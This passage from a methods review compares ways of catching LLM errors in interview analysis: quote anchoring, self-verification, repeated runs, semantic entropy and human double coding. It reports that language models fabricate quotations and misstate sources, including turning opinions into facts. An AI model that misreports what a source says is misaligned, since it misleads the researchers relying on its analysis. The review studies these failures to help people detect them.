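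The tools rarely invented names or numbers, although several of the errors were fabricated quotations. More often, a tool described a source in a way the text didn't support, for example as "written for a general audience". The tools also turned opinions into facts, which the researchers call attribution drift. For example, a senator's view at a hearing became a statement of fact about the dangers of TikTok. In the nurses' interviews, this would turn Nurse A's "nobody told us why" into "management gave no reason for the changes". Readers could catch the change if the output included the quote and the speaker's name.

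NotebookLM's lower rate is consistent with citations helping, but the comparison can't isolate their effect. The products also differ in their models and document handling, and the researchers couldn't see or control settings such as temperature. The sample is small, and if all three tools were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap this large between NotebookLM and the other two about 15% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Hagar and colleagues call the findings directional. A proper test would give one model the same documents and queries with and without a citation requirement.

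### Checking the output in further passes

Another option is to use an entailment model or an LLM judge to check each claim after it is written. This directly tests whether the source supports the claim, which document citations don't do. It takes at least one extra model call per claim, and even good checkers wrongly flag many sound claims. It also can't find what the analysis left out.

In multi-pass verification, the model that wrote the analysis also checks it. *Improving Quantized Model Performance in Qualitative Analysis with Multi-Pass Prompt Verification* tested this on 82 interviews about workplace privacy. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, both in its original 16-bit form and in quantized versions, which store the model's numbers with fewer bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The procedure had four steps:

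1. The model extracts themes and sub-themes with exact supporting quotes.
2. A second prompt tells it to remove any theme or quote that the transcript doesn't support.
3. The model counts how often each remaining theme appears.
4. Another prompt tells it to correct the counts.

The model repeated a check if it found errors, and two cycles were enough for 93% of transcripts. The whole procedure added 34.7% to the running time. The table gives hallucination rates for four of the eleven versions, separately for participants who knew about privacy and those who didn't:

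| Version of the model | Experts: before | Experts: after | Non-experts: before | Non-experts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2% | 1% | 22% | 9% |
| 4-bit (NF4) | 5% | 3% | 25% | 11% |
| 3-bit (HQQ) | 20% | 14% | 40% | 22% |
| 2-bit (SPQR) | 30% | 22% | 50% | 30% |

These hallucination rates include both fabricated quotes and theme counts that were off by more than 10%. It's also unclear whether the checks account for all of the improvement, because the paper says the "after" condition also included a new prompt design.

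A more serious problem is that the figures are suspiciously regular. In all eleven versions, the rate for non-experts is exactly 20 points higher than the rate for experts before verification and exactly 8 points higher afterwards. Real measurements would almost never be this consistent, and the researchers don't explain the pattern. Somebody should replicate the study before anyone relies on the size of the improvement.

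The same group has also tried to prevent hallucinations earlier in the process. In *Performance Evaluation of LLM Hallucination Reduction Strategies for Reliable Qualitative Analysis*, Adeseye, Isoaho and Mohammad (2026) identified 12 types of hallucination in qualitative analysis and examined their causes. To reduce them, they refined the system prompts, filtered noise from the transcripts, and fed the text to the model in controlled batches instead of one large input. *Novel Textual Data Cleaning Techniques for Cybersecurity Recommendation Extraction and Prioritization* tested the cleaning step on 82 interviews and reported significantly fewer hallucinations. Adeseye et al. (2026) combined several layers of checks on 6,030 pairs of interview questions and answers and reduced hallucinated matches to 1.2%. People confirmed the results by hand, so the 1.2% figure isn't the error rate of an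 unaided model.

In *AI Annotation Orchestration*, a different group (Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash label the tutoring moves, such as "giving hint", in 1,881 messages by maths tutors. Average agreement with the reference labels (κ) was 0.32 without verification, 0.64 when each model reviewed its own labels, and 0.44 when a different model reviewed them. Some pairs of models did worse with verification than without it, apparently because the reviewing model was too strict.

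The unverified baseline is oddly low, which may make the doubling less impressive than it looks. The reference labels were those on which a human coder and Gemini agreed, and where they differed, a second person chose between their labels. Because the reference was built this way, Gemini's labels from that stage match about 87% of it. It is unclear why the same model did so poorly in the unverified condition. If something about that condition held the models back, the checks may have fixed an avoidable problem.

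A model that misread "It changed twice in March" as a remark about pay may well misread it again during self-verification. Self-verification is also unnecessary for checking whether a quote exists, since a string search is more reliable and takes almost no computation.

### Repeated runs and shared errors

A model that makes a random error in one run probably won't repeat it in the next, so analysts can run the same prompt several times, or give it to several models, and keep only what recurs. Six runs cost six times as much as one, but Jain, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, put the total at 15 to 20 cents per transcript, compared with $20 to $40 for human coding.

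Jain and colleagues ran three models six times each on an interview with an art therapist who works with ketamine patients. They treated themes with similar embeddings as the same theme and kept those that appeared in at least half of a model's runs. Average agreement between runs was high, with κ from 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only one of the 15 themes they kept appeared in all six runs. Nobody coded the interview by hand for comparison, so the study measured consistency and not accuracy, as they acknowledge.

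Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy when the runs share a cause of error. Suppose five models each misread 20% of passages. If their errors were independent, all five would misread the same passage only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). But if the same 20% of passages are hard for all five, and each model gives the most likely wrong reading of those passages 90% of the time, all five agree on that reading for 0.2 × 0.9⁵, or about 12%, of passages. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a paper that favours consensus methods, calls this the shared-error floor, because no measure of agreement can detect those errors.

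Answers that stay the same across repeated samples can still often be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and maths questions, with 50 samples per question in each run. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples for 77% of its results, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but about as accurate. When Ding shuffled the multiple-choice options, both models often changed their answers, so part of their consistency came from a bias towards certain positions in the list.

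Using several models helps only to a limited extent because models often make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models have more errors in common. Models from the same company also share slightly more errors, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied models as judges, found that models from different providers were about as correlated as models from the same provider.

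These studies mostly used multiple-choice questions, which make identical errors more likely than free text does. *Agreement Is Not Quality* is closer to interview research. Five models and three trained people applied 72 codes to messages that teachers had sent to an AI assistant. When only one model assigned a code, a human coder had also assigned it 12% of the time. When all five did, the figure was 63%. Agreement was therefore informative, but well short of proof. (The other 37% weren't necessarily errors, since the human coders made mistakes too.)

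Repeated runs are probably most useful for deciding what to read more closely, such as a theme that appears in two runs out of six. The quotes still need to be checked even when a theme appears in all six.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy turns disagreement between runs into a score. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation. Software samples several answers to the same question and groups those that entail each other, so that differences in wording don't count. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is:

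H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

Suppose an analyst asks a model ten times why Nurse A was tired. Five answers are that no reason was given, three are that the rota was the cause, and two are that the workload was. The entropy of these answers, H, is 1.03 with natural logarithms, or 0.45 after dividing by the maximum for ten answers (log 10), which is a clear warning. But if all ten answers are that the rota was the cause, H is 0, even though the transcript doesn't support any of them.

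*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that about 12% of a small Llama model's hallucinations on a reading test were identical in all ten runs. It proposes training models to vary their answers more when they are uncertain, so that comparing runs can reveal more hallucinations.

Semantic entropy also takes a lot of computation for long analyses. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) used 25 samples per prompt and compared every claim with each sample. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes later detectors that need less computation and estimate uncertainty from a model's internal state, but many commercial services don't provide access to that state.

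A high semantic entropy score is hard to interpret in interview analysis. One run might read "my team kept me going" as friendship and another as a sign of poor management. The score rises because these readings differ in meaning, but both may be reasonable. The score is much better suited to factual questions, such as who looked for another job, than to themes.

### Training models to cite or decline

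Developers can also train models to cite. LongCite, for example, trained small models to point to numbered sentences, while ReClaim trains one model to write claims and a second to supply a passage for each. In Yeginbergen and colleagues' comparison, ReClaim's benefit depended on the underlying model. With Qwen, ReClaim scored 44 for finding the right biomedical passages, while forced copying without special training scored 17. With Gemma, ReClaim scored 10 and forced copying scored 21.

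GopherCite is the classic example of a system that can decline to answer. Its answers passed human review more often when it could skip the questions with the lowest reward-model scores. Declining reduces errors but also leads to missed answers, which in interview research may mean missing findings.

Few interview teams could train a model themselves, since that takes thousands of labelled examples and an open model. They can choose a model that developers have already trained to cite, and let it return nothing when there is no evidence. Training makes good citations more likely but doesn't guarantee that any particular one is correct, so each one still needs the same checks.

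### Human double coding

Long before language models, qualitative researchers checked reliability by having two people code the same transcripts independently, measure their agreement, and discuss the differences. Because both coders read the source, they can catch misread quotes, unsupported codes and passages that one of them overlooked, which is a wider range of errors than any automatic method covers.

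Human coding is slow, however. Raza and colleagues report that researchers needed about 30 hours for nine long transcripts, or more than three hours each. Agreement between coders is also often modest. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, the three coders had trained together for three rounds, but their average overlap was only 0.52 (the number of codes that two coders both assigned to a message, divided by the number that either assigned). *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that reliability varied widely between studies and sometimes fell below accepted thresholds, though its coders had no training. Some of the low scores also came from rare labels. In four studies, coders agreed on more than 85% of items, but chance-corrected agreement was below 0.45.

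Human coders can share errors too. *Agreement Is Not Quality* had an education researcher compare pairs of coded messages without knowing who or what had coded them. The researcher preferred the human coding in 51.5% of the decisive comparisons with models, which is no better than chance. For some codes, the human coders agreed with one another fairly well, but the researcher sided with the models. Where coders disagreed about one such code, for skills in English language arts, the researcher endorsed it 61% of the time when a model had applied it and 30% when a person had. The human coders had apparently all read the code too narrowly, though another expert might have sided with them.

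### What each method covers

| Method | Does the quote exist? | Does it support the claim? | Does it represent the material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote anchoring with text and speaker checks | Yes | No, but a reader can compare the two | No |
| Retrieval with document citations | No | No, but a reader can search the document | No, and the search may miss evidence |
| Claim-by-claim checking | No | Yes, with errors | No |
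| Multi-pass self-verification | Partly; string search is better | Partly | Partly, if it corrects the counts |
| Repeated runs or several models | Catches unstable quotes | Catches unstable claims | Finds some missed themes |
| Semantic entropy | No | Catches unstable claims | No |
| Training to cite or decline | Only if software copies the text | More often, but without a check | No |
| Human double coding | Yes, if the coders check the wording | Yes, with disagreements | Yes, if they read everything |

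No single automatic method covers all three of existence, support and representation. Quote anchoring and claim-by-claim checking together cover the first two. Adding repeated runs helps with representation but doesn't guarantee it, because all the models can overlook the same thing. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, 32% of the codes that people had assigned were not assigned by any of the five models.

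Two combinations cover all three. The thorough one is human double coding of every transcript, plus a string search to catch the quotes that people alter. The cheaper one uses a model for the full set and people for a sample:

1. The model returns claims with quotes, segment IDs and speakers, and software checks them.
2. An entailment model or LLM judge flags doubtful claims, and a person reviews the flags and a random sample of the claims that passed.
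3. Two people code a random selection of complete transcripts without seeing the model's output, and then look for what it missed.

At the pace Raza and colleagues report, coding 50 long interviews by hand would take about 170 hours. Coding ten would take about 33 hours, plus time to review claims. Ten interviews can reveal a common omission but may not include a view that only one participant holds, so a team looking for rare views would have to read the other 40 as well.
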